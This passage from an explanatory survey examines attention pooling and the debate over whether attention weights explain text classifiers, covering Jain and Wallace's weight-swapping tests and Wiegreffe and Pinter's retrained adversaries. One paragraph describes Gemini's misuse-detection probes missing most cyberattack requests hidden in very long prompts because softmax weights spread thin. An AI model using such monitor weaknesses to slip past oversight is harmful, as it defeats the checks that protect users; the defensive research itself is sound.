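|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 67.0% | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Yelp 2014 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Yelp 2015 | 69.9% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 47.8% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 75.2% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 62.9% | 62.9% | 63.6% |

Attention gave a small gain on all six datasets, 0.6 to 1.2 points over the better of the two fixed rules. An earlier LSTM that read each document as one long sequence scored 58.2 percent on the 2015 Yelp reviews, nearly 12 points below the hierarchical network with mean pooling.

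Yang and colleagues wrote that attention "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Besides showing sample maps, they collected the attention weights of the word "good" across the whole Yelp 2013 test set and sorted them by the rating of the review. The weights were mostly near zero in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while those for "bad" fell.

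This is better evidence than a handful of pictures, since nobody chose the cases. It shows that the weight of a word depends on its context, as Yang and colleagues claimed. They also concluded that "good" plays a more important role in reviews with higher ratings, but that conclusion needs more evidence. "Good" could have a low weight in a one-star review simply because "terrible" is in the same sentence and takes most of the weight. They did not test their conclusion by changing the weights or the words, as Jain and Wallace later did with single-text classifiers.

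In their maps, Yang and colleagues multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight. Multiplying by the sentence's weight itself would give the word's share of the document, but words in low-weight sentences would nearly disappear. For example, a word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.04 has a share of 0.02, but the map shades it as 0.10.

### Pooling and attention between words

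Both models use attention once, at the end, to turn many hidden states into a few vectors. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, put it inside the recurrent network. Their LSTM scores every earlier word against the current one, and computes the new state from a weighted average of all the earlier states instead of only the last one. The query therefore changes with each word, and the weights link pairs of words. As the network reads their example sentence, "The FBI is chasing a criminal on the run", it computes a new set of weights at each word. On a standard test of predicting the next word, their model reached a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the predictions are) of 108, compared with 115 for an ordinary LSTM.

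The term "self-attention" refers to two designs, which causes confusion. Chen, Ling and Zhu call them self-attention networks and self-attention pooling. A self-attention network computes a new vector for every word from the other words. They put the Transformer and the model of Cheng, Dong and Lapata in this group. Pooling produces a fixed number of vectors for the entire text. For a text of n words, each head in the Transformer's encoder computes n sets of weights, each with a query derived from one of the words. The model of Lin and colleagues computes 30 sets whatever the length, using the same queries for every text. A map of its weights can show which positions went into the embedding, but not which words relate to each other.

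Chen, Ling and Zhu generalized the pooling kind of attention. In their version, each of the 600 numbers in a hidden state has its own set of weights over the words. Suppose the hidden states of two words are (4, 1) and (2, 3). Ordinary attention with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives (3, 2). With separate weights, the first number can come entirely from the first word and the second entirely from the second, which gives (4, 3), the same result as max pooling. Max pooling, mean pooling and the attention of Lin and colleagues are all special cases of this design.

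The model reached 66.55 percent on Yelp, 82.63 on the tweets and 86.6 on SNLI, all above their max-pooling baseline. These figures again depend on a penalty for similar rows, which they call heads. Without one, accuracy on Yelp was 65.25 percent, just below the 65.30 they got from mean pooling, and accuracy on the tweets was 82.18, just below max pooling. The penalty that helped most on Yelp pushes apart the learned matrices that produce the attention scores and doesn't act directly on the attention weights.

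The extra flexibility makes the weights harder to read. With five heads, each word has 3,000 weights, and a map of one sentence is five grids of 600 columns each. Chen and colleagues used such grids to check whether the heads repeated each other, and did not claim that the grids explain a prediction.

### Attention pooling in 2025 and 2026

Transformers have replaced BiLSTMs as encoders in most text-embedding models, which turn a document into one vector so that a search engine can compare it with a search query. Transformers also produce one hidden state per token, so these models need a way to combine the states. *C2LLM Technical Report* (2025) describes code-search models that pool by multihead attention, and reports record results on a code-retrieval benchmark. *NV-Embed* (2024) instead uses each token's hidden state as an attention query, which attends to a trained table of 512 vectors.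 Mean pooling then combines the results, so this layer produces no ranking of the words.

Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) found no advantage in attention pooling for Google's small embedding model. In *EmbeddingGemma*, they compared it with mean pooling and with taking only the first or last token. Mean pooling averaged 53.6 across the types of task in a multilingual benchmark, and the alternatives scored between 52.6 and 53.1. They called it counterintuitive that mean pooling did better, since it has no parameters to learn. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) reported a similar result for a BiLSTM much like Lin's. Over 40 runs, its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.270 with mean pooling and 0.254 with attention, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

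Learned queries have also become common in probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished language model, leaving the model itself unchanged. It may detect a dangerous request, or predict whether the model's answer is correct. In an attention probe, each head has a learned query q and a learned vector v, and the output adds up over the heads

Σⱼ αⱼ (v · hⱼ)

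where the weights αⱼ are the softmax of the scores q · hⱼ. The query does the same work as a row of Wₛ₂. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that reads text and images has answered correctly, starts the query near zero. The weights are then almost uniform, and training begins from something close to mean pooling.

How attention probes compare with mean pooling varies with the task and the number of queries. In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a series of tests on two small Gemma language models, eight-head probes mostly beat mean pooling on one collection of datasets, while single-head probes had mixed results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a single-head attention probe was consistently worse than mean pooling at reproducing a safety classifier's outputs.

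EleutherAI also looked at the attention weights of its single-head probes and found them "sometimes illuminating". On a set of short biographies, for example, the probe put its weight on gender-related words. These weights indicate where in the language model's hidden states the probe found useful information, but the language model may have written its own answer without using that information.

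Google DeepMind has used its research on probes to help protect Gemini from misuse, and the work revealed a practical weakness of the softmax. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10 percent of these requests in short prompts, but 88 percent in very long ones.

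The weights sum to one over the entire prompt, so a few informative tokens receive a smaller share as the prompt grows. If ten tokens each score 5 points higher than all the others, they receive 60 percent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but less than 0.2 percent among 900,000.

Adding long prompts to the training data lowered the share of missed attacks to 1.3 percent but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the pooling. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 percent of the attacks in long ones.

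## Jain and Wallace: swapping the attention weights

Lin et al. and Yang et al. judged their attention maps mostly by looking at them. In 2019 Jain and Wallace tested such maps by experiment. As far as they knew, nobody had formally checked the assumption behind the maps, that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. Wallace himself had relied on this assumption three years earlier, in a paper that presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability.

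Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a map of the new weights explains it as well as the original map does, even though the two maps highlight different words.

### Two encoders and twelve datasets

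The main model is a BiLSTM with additive attention, whose weighted average goes to a single output layer. For contrast, Jain and Wallace trained a model with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately from the others. In that model the hidden state for "film" contains nothing about "dull", so a weight on a hidden state is also a weight on a word. (They also tried scaled dot-product scores instead of additive ones, with generally comparable results.)

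Seven of the datasets are for sorting texts into two groups: sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), news articles about business or world affairs (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and one for telling acute from chronic anemia. Four more are for question answering: CNN news articles, where the model has to fill in a missing name, and three sets of artificial stories (bAbI), whose questions require one, two or three facts. The last is SNLI, the sentence pairs that Lin and colleagues used. Average text length ranges from 8 words in the simplest stories to more than 2,000 in the anemia summaries.

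When the task includes a question or a second sentence, the network uses it as the query for scoring the words of the main text. The single-text classifiers use a learned query, as Lin's model did.

### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

To compare two rankings of the same words, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of words the rankings put in the same order:

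τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (total number of pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose "dull", "slow" and "film" have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and importance scores of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Both rankings put "dull" above the other two words, but they order "slow" and "film" differently. They agree on two pairs of words and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

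One of their importance measures was the gradient score that Feng and colleagues had used, without its sign. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so the score measures how the output responds to a word when the attention on that word stays as the map shows it. The other was leave-one-out removal, for which they measured the change in the output by the total variation distance:

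TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p and q are the probabilities of each possible answer before and after the change. With two answers, the distance is the size of the change in either probability, so going from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40) gives 0.30.

The table gives the average τ between attention weights and each importance measure. Where an entry is a range, it covers the classes of a dataset or the three sets of stories.

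| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
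| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

These numbers come from the May 2019 preprint. In the conference version, Jain and Wallace report somewhat different ones, such as 0.34 and 0.36 for SST and 0.24 for CNN, but the pattern is the same.

A τ of 0.4 means that attention and gradients rank 70 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure is about 55 percent for the hockey and baseball posts and ranges from 74 to 92 percent for the averaging encoder. In the abstract, Jain and Wallace describe attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, which is a little strong, since every average in the table is positive. Their answer in the introduction, "only weakly and inconsistently", fits the numbers better.

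Because the averaging encoder did so much better, Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the difference, since each of its hidden states can draw on every word. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this with the finding that attention weights match the leave-one-out importance of hidden states more closely than that of input words.

Gradients and leave-one-out scores, the two importance measures, also agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. On average, the τ between them was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out scores, with SNLI as the only exception. It was about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients.

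### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights to see whether different weights would change the prediction. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, reassigned its weights to random positions, and recomputed the output. They did this 100 times per text and took the median total variation distance from the original output.

Jain and Wallace were most interested in texts where one word had a very large weight, because those attention maps seem to give the clearest reason for the model's output. In many of these texts, the median change in output after swapping the weights was still small.

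Shuffling only rearranges the existing weights. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones without changing the prediction. They call the results adversarial weights. To measure how far apart two sets of weights are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ βᵢ log(βᵢ/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average of αᵢ and βᵢ. The divergence is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when no position has weight in both sets. For (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) it is 0.46.

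The search takes one text at a time and adjusts the alternative weights β directly to

maximize JSD(α, β), subject to TVD(original output, new output) ≤ ε

They set ε to 0.01 for classification and to 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes add up. They searched for several alternative sets of weights at once, favoring sets that differed from each other. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum. This was only slightly harder when one of the original weights was large.

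Their main example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights emphasize "waste", and the model's output is 0.01, or strongly negative. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006, and τ between attention and gradients was 0.29. The search found weights that emphasize "was" instead and also give 0.01. Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the word "was" made the output negative. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. But the BiLSTM's hidden state at "was" may carry the same negative evidence as the one at "waste". If so, the mistake is labeling that state with the word "was".

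Diabetes was an exception. When the model detected the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the original ones. For patients without a diabetes label, very different weights gave the same answer. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the predicted probability falls considerably when those words get too little weight. A summary with none of these words looks negative however the weights are distributed.

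### Why different weights can give the same answer

The output layer multiplies the weighted average by a learned vector θ and turns the result into a probability. Multiplying the average by θ gives the same result as multiplying each hidden state by θ first and averaging afterwards:

score = θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …) = α₁(θ · h₁) + α₂(θ · h₂) + …

Each position therefore has a fixed value, θ · hᵢ, which it would give the score if it had all the weight. Take three positions and move most of the weight from the first to the last:

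| Values of the three positions | Probability with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Probability with weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.973 | 0.550 |

In the top row, the scores are 2.0 and 1.915, and the probabilities differ by 0.009, which is within the limit of 0.01. An average can't fall outside the range of the values it combines, so every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.870 and 0.891. In the bottom row, which resembles a positive diabetes case, the scores are 3.6 and 0.2. The first position has to keep at least 0.82 of the weight for the probability to stay within 0.01 of the original.

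In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) give a reason why the top row may be common in LSTMs. An LSTM's hidden states for a text often point in similar directions, and when they do, almost any weights produce a similar average. They measured this similarity as the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. On datasets that largely overlap with those of Jain and Wallace, an ordinary LSTM scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while randomly directed vectors scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

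They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. On the hockey and baseball posts, this reduced the similarity measure from 0.77 to 0.15, while accuracy fell only from 93.6 to 91.0 percent. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs significantly. This is good evidence that similar hidden states cause at least part of the effect, but they do not explain all of it. The ordinary LSTM scored 0.61 on the diabetes data, higher than on several other datasets, although Jain and Wallace had found that the weights matter in positive diabetes cases. The cosine does not measure the vectors' lengths or their alignment with θ, and a small difference between vectors along θ can have a large effect.

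Very different weights can also give the same answer when the positions have very different values. Suppose the values are 4, 2 and 0. Putting nearly all the weight on the middle position gives a score of about 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The divergence between these two sets of weights is close to the maximum. A long text has many such combinations, so finding one does not show that the weights are unimportant. Shuffling the weights tests that better because it measures the effect of a typical change.

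The limit of 0.01 also allows larger changes in the score when the model is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.60, and 0.02 to −3.89, so for the film review with "waste" any score below −3.89 would have passed. Near a probability of 0.5, the same limit allows the score to move by only 0.04. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed the evidence considerably without a visible effect on the output.

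### Noise in τ and the lack of a ground truth

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. τ counts every pair of words equally, and most pairs in a long text consist of two words that hardly matter. The hockey and baseball posts average 115 words. If attention and gradients agreed completely on the five most important words and ranked the other 110 at random, τ would be about 0.09, in line with the 0.08 and 0.13 that Jain and Wallace measured. So their lowest correlations are compatible with attention picking out exactly the most important words.

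The diabetes results support the same conclusion. The average τ with gradients was 0.38 for positive cases and 0.47 for negative ones, even though the attention weights had much more effect on the output in positive cases. In a summary of more than 1,800 words, five decisive words appear in only about half a percent of the word pairs that τ compares.

Jain and Wallace reply that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and the correlations for the averaging encoder. This shows that noise is not the only cause of attention's weak correlation with these two measures. However, gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure effects on the output, so they may agree even about words with tiny effects, while attention agrees with them only about the important words. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree strongly with them about the top-ranked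 words.

Mohankumar and colleagues say that τ often misleads for this reason. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks, so a few large values can count for more than many small ones. The correlation between attention weights and gradients in their ordinary LSTM was 0.71 on SST, 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.58 on CNN, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews, 0.19 on pairs of questions from the website Quora and 0.16 on the stories requiring two facts. Even so, attention weights do not reliably rank all the words in a text. Whether they find the most important ones seems to depend on the task.

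Jain and Wallace conceded that neither importance measure is a ground truth and that it is subjective how high the correlation should be. Still, they thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who uses attention as an explanation. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, doubted this because several rankings may be equally faithful to the same model. They compared attention with five newer importance measures on five datasets, using the same BiLSTM design and DistilBERT, a small Transformer.

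| Average τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between attention and the other measures | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Among the other measures | 0.43 | 0.11 |

For the BiLSTM, attention was the outlier, as in Jain and Wallace's results. For DistilBERT, the other measures agreed even less with each other than with attention, which Neely and colleagues had combined across layers into one weight per word. If low agreement proved a method wrong, nearly all of these methods would be wrong. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging explanations by how well they agree with each other.

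A narrower conclusion survives without a ground truth, namely that the weights do not reliably rank words by the effect of removing them.

### Unlikely weights and more than one explanation

The network did not produce the adversarial weights, and Jain and Wallace admit that its scoring layer might be unlikely to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), object that the search detaches the weights from the part of the model that computes them. The experiment still shows that the output layer would have given the same answer with very different weights, but not that the trained network would ever assign such weights to that text or that another network would learn them.

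Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that two maps may both be right, since a prediction can have several plausible explanations and the search may have found another one. They would want a map to highlight all of them, but accept that other people may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, which Chaszczewicz reproduces, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The original weights emphasize the garden Sandra went to, and the alternative weights emphasize the one John went to. The output changes by only 0.003. Chaszczewicz points out that John's destination is irrelevant to the question. But both positions hold "garden", the correct answer, so it is unsurprising that a model gives the same answer from either. A story that sent John to the kitchen would have been a better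 test.

In the conference version, Jain and Wallace draw a more cautious conclusion about such cases than in the preprint. They write that if alternative weights leave the output unchanged, the original ones "do not provide unique explanation for predictions". This conclusion holds despite the objection. An attention map may show one way to reach the answer from the hidden states, but a reader can't assume it is the only way.

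### Sentence pairs and translation

Jain and Wallace left tests of translation for later work and thought that people more often want explanations from classifiers. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled the attention weights of trained models on a wider range of tasks and measured the loss in performance.

| Task | Original performance | Loss after shuffling |
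|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4% | 1.7 points |
| IMDB | 90.7% | 5.1 points |
| AG News | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| SNLI | 75.7% | 41.0 points |
| CNN questions | 63.4% | 54.8 points |
| English–German image captions | 31.3 BLEU | 29.7 BLEU |

The small losses on the first three tasks agree with what Jain and Wallace reported. On SNLI, accuracy falls to about that of guessing among three answers, and translation fails almost entirely. Jain and Wallace also tested SNLI and question answering and drew the same general conclusion about them. Their search can still succeed on these tasks, since it only has to find one alternative set of weights per text. But the claim that random shuffling often makes little difference holds mainly for classifying single texts.

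Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to the query. A single-text classifier has no second text or decoder state to score the words against, so they regard its weights as a gate and argue that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The positive diabetes cases count against this explanation, because they come from a single-text classifier whose weights clearly matter. The number of places in the text that contain the evidence may be more important. The verdict of a film review usually appears in several places, while the answer to a question may appear only once.

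Shuffling the weights at every word of a translation also lets errors build up, since each wrong word affects the next. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this by changing the weights for one output word at a time and leaving the rest of the translation alone. They counted how often a German-to-English LSTM still produced the same word when the largest weight was no longer on the original position.

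| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights everywhere | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these | 68% | 21% |

In one sentence, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" even when "verfügbar" had no weight and most of the weight was on "alle" ("all"). Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. The percentages are minimums, because other weights might have preserved more words. But their test is more lenient than Jain and Wallace's, because a word counts as preserved even if its probability drops sharply.

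Moradi and colleagues' results are fairly favorable to attention for content words, such as nouns and verbs. Of these words, 79 percent survived none of the three changes, while 83 percent survived when all the weight was put on the position that already had the most. Function words, such as "the" and "of", depend more on the English words already written. The marker that ends the sentence survived at least one of the changes 94 percent of the time, so they advise against using attention weights to find out why a translation stopped too early.

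## Wiegreffe and Pinter: retraining the model instead

Jain and Wallace swapped the attention weights and left the rest of the network as it was. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained models to find out whether a model could learn to produce such different weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace answered with another post and revised their paper. *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk by Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), summarizes both posts.

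In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments convincing, although the blog post had argued that rank correlation is not always a suitable measure. Their two objections concern the alternative weights.

### Weights without a model behind them

The scoring layer that computes the attention weights is trained together with the encoder and the output layer. If a researcher replaces the attention weights with others, the result is no longer the model that training produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this removes the reason people treated the weights as an explanation, which was that the model had learned to attend to those words.

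Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Their search could put the weight on "was" in one review and on "the" in the next, with no rule connecting the two choices. A scoring layer must compute the weights for every review from the same learned numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace did not find a model that produces the alternative weights, so those weights are not equally good explanations.

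According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary of the reply, Jain and Wallace agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than a single map, but asked why researchers then show maps of a handful of examples. The question is fair, because if weights mean something only together with the layer that computes them, a picture of the weights alone leaves out what a reader needs.

### One explanation or the only one

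Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that attention may provide "an explanation" without providing "the explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 words, and many ways of weighting them give nearly the same output, so they are not surprised that a search finds another such weighting.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether a rival attention map counts against the original depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, a second one proves nothing, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If the explanation has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a meaningful requirement. We don't understand a model by looking at its attention weights if it can give the same prediction with several very different sets of them.

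Jain and Wallace asked in reply whether we can learn from attention which of several valid causes the model used. Suppose again that "dull" and "slow" are each enough for a negative verdict. A map that highlights "slow" neither refutes nor supports one that highlights "dull". The objection therefore removes an argument against attention but doesn't provide one for it.

Jain and Wallace made concessions to both objections in their revised paper. Wiegreffe and Pinter read its firm conclusions as applying only to LSTM models, so they tested only LSTMs.

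### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt the BiLSTM classifier on six of the original datasets. (They left out the drug-reaction tweets because some had disappeared from Twitter.) They report F1 for the positive class, which combines precision, the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of the positive texts that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

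The score depends on how common positive texts are. A program that labels every text positive would score 0.33 on the diabetes test set, where one summary in five is positive, but 0.78 on the anemia set and 0.67 on the two film review sets.

In the first test they trained the model again with the attention weights fixed at equal values, which turns attention into mean pooling.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
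|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Attention adds almost nothing on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from the later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They argue that if a task does not need attention, getting the same answers on it with shuffled weights is no evidence against attention in general. They kept SST as a borderline case.

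Training an LSTM with equal weights is a useful check on the choice of dataset, but it concerns the task more than any particular model. That LSTM could adapt its hidden states to equal weights, so the original LSTM may still depend on its learned weights, even on a task where another model does well without them. If learned attention improves performance, that shows weighting the hidden states unequally helps, but not that the weights identify the reasons for an answer.

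An attention map of an AG News article has dark and light words like any other, so a reader can't tell from it that the model could have done without the differences in weight.

### How much do maps vary anyway?

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program give different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the classifier from eight other random starting points and compared the attention weights with the original model's on each text. Like Jain and Wallace, they measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be at most 0.69.

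On SST the weights were surprisingly stable, but on the diabetes data they already differed widely for patients without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace had found very different adversarial weights for these same patients, a finding Wiegreffe and Pinter consider less impressive given this ordinary variation.

One could also draw the opposite conclusion. If merely restarting the training changes the map but not the answer, a reader has reason to distrust the map even without an adversary. Jain and Wiegreffe later listed high variation between random seeds as evidence against attention being a faithful explanation. But two runs that give the same answers may have learned to rely on different words, in which case each map could be right about its own model. Comparing seeds gives a baseline for judging other differences, but it can't show by itself whether the maps are faithful.

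### Lending the weights to a simpler model

The third test takes the weights out of the LSTM altogether. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word on its own, so that no information passes between neighbors. They then imposed a fixed set of attention weights on it for every text:

score = θ · (α₁ tanh(Wx₁ + b) + α₂ tanh(Wx₂ + b) + …)

The network learns W, b and θ, but must use the α it is given in both training and testing. If the attention weights pick out informative words, they should help even a model that doesn't use context. The table shows F1 with attention weights from four sources, including the adversary, a model trained to attend differently that is described below.

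| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights also let it beat the full LSTM with equal weights, though on SST only by 0.824 to 0.822. The weights therefore carry information that a different, separately trained model can use, so they are not arbitrary.

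However, weights can be useful to a second model without being faithful to the first. For example, an LSTM could put all its weight on a comma when a review is positive and on a full stop when it is negative. It could still classify reviews well, because its hidden states at those positions can encode the sentiment of the whole review. The small model, given these weights, would soon learn that a comma means "positive" and score about as well as the LSTM. The attention map would then seem to show which words were important, although the punctuation had nothing to do with the LSTM's prediction. This can happen because the LSTM computes its weights after reading the entire text, so they can reveal the answer as well as the location of the evidence.

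A low score is equally hard to interpret. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a post for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) describe a vector for "movie" that is only 80 percent "movie", with the other 20 percent coming from "the" and "good". An LSTM may rely heavily on such a vector because it carries information from "good". The small model receives the same weight but only the word "movie", which doesn't help. The weight would then fail the test even though it correctly showed which hidden state the LSTM used.

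The test does measure whether the highlighted words indicate the answer on their own, which matters to people reading an attention map. This is closer to how they read the map than to how the LSTM works.

### Training the adversary

For the fourth test Wiegreffe and Pinter did what they had found missing in the earlier experiments. They trained a complete second model, the adversary, to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text the adversary minimizes

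L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ × KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a stands for the adversary and b for the original, or base, model. The first term is the total variation distance between their predictions. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights,

KL(αₐ ‖ α_b) = Σᵢ αₐᵢ log(αₐᵢ / α_bᵢ)

and λ sets how much the adversary gains from attending differently. Suppose the base model's weights are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the adversary can switch to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) at the price of a prediction distance of 0.02. The divergence is 2.46. With λ = 0.001 the switch earns 0.0025, which is less than it costs, so the adversary does better by keeping the original weights. With λ = 0.01 it earns 0.025 and is worth making.

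Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a series of adversaries with increasing λ to trace how far the weights can move and how this affects the predictions. The table gives three settings for each dataset. The first has no pressure to attend differently, the second is the one they highlight as the best among those with an average divergence above 0.4, and the third produced the largest divergence or tied for it.

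| Dataset | λ | F1 | Distance between predictions | Divergence between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| | 0.01 | 0.643 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| | 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.086 | 0.693 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
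| | 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.047 | 0.653 |
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| | 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.039 | 0.691 |

They plotted these results as curves, with the divergence between the weights on the x-axis and the distance between the predictions on the y-axis. If a curve stays flat, the weights can change a great deal before the predictions change much, whereas an early rise means the predictions depend on the weights.

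Most of the curves stay flat at first, which Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. On SST, the attention weights could diverge further with almost no change in the predictions. The clearest exception is the diabetes dataset, where the curve rises early, consistent with Jain and Wallace's findings.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the results of the text-by-text search, which lie well below their own curves. For the same change in the weights, the search affected the predictions less than any trained model did. They call the impression the search gave "a considerable exaggeration". In their example, a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

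Despite the exaggeration, Wiegreffe and Pinter's results still support much of Jain and Wallace's case. With λ = 0.001, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the base model. This adversary is a complete, trained model that classifies just as well as the base model but produces very different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

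Jain and Wiegreffe showed the curves again in 2023 and added a second, less favorable reading of the rising ones. The distances on the vertical axis are small even where the curve is steep. At the far end, where the weights hardly overlap with the originals, the average distance is still between 0.04 and 0.09. But an average over all texts can hide large changes in a few, and on the diabetes data F1 fell by 0.13 at that point.

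The adversarial model has its own encoder, so it may store the evidence at different positions from the original model and then attend to those. Each model's attention map could therefore be a correct account of that model's own computation. The experiment shows that the data and the predictions do not determine the map, but it cannot show that either map misdescribes its model.

### The adversary's weights as a guide

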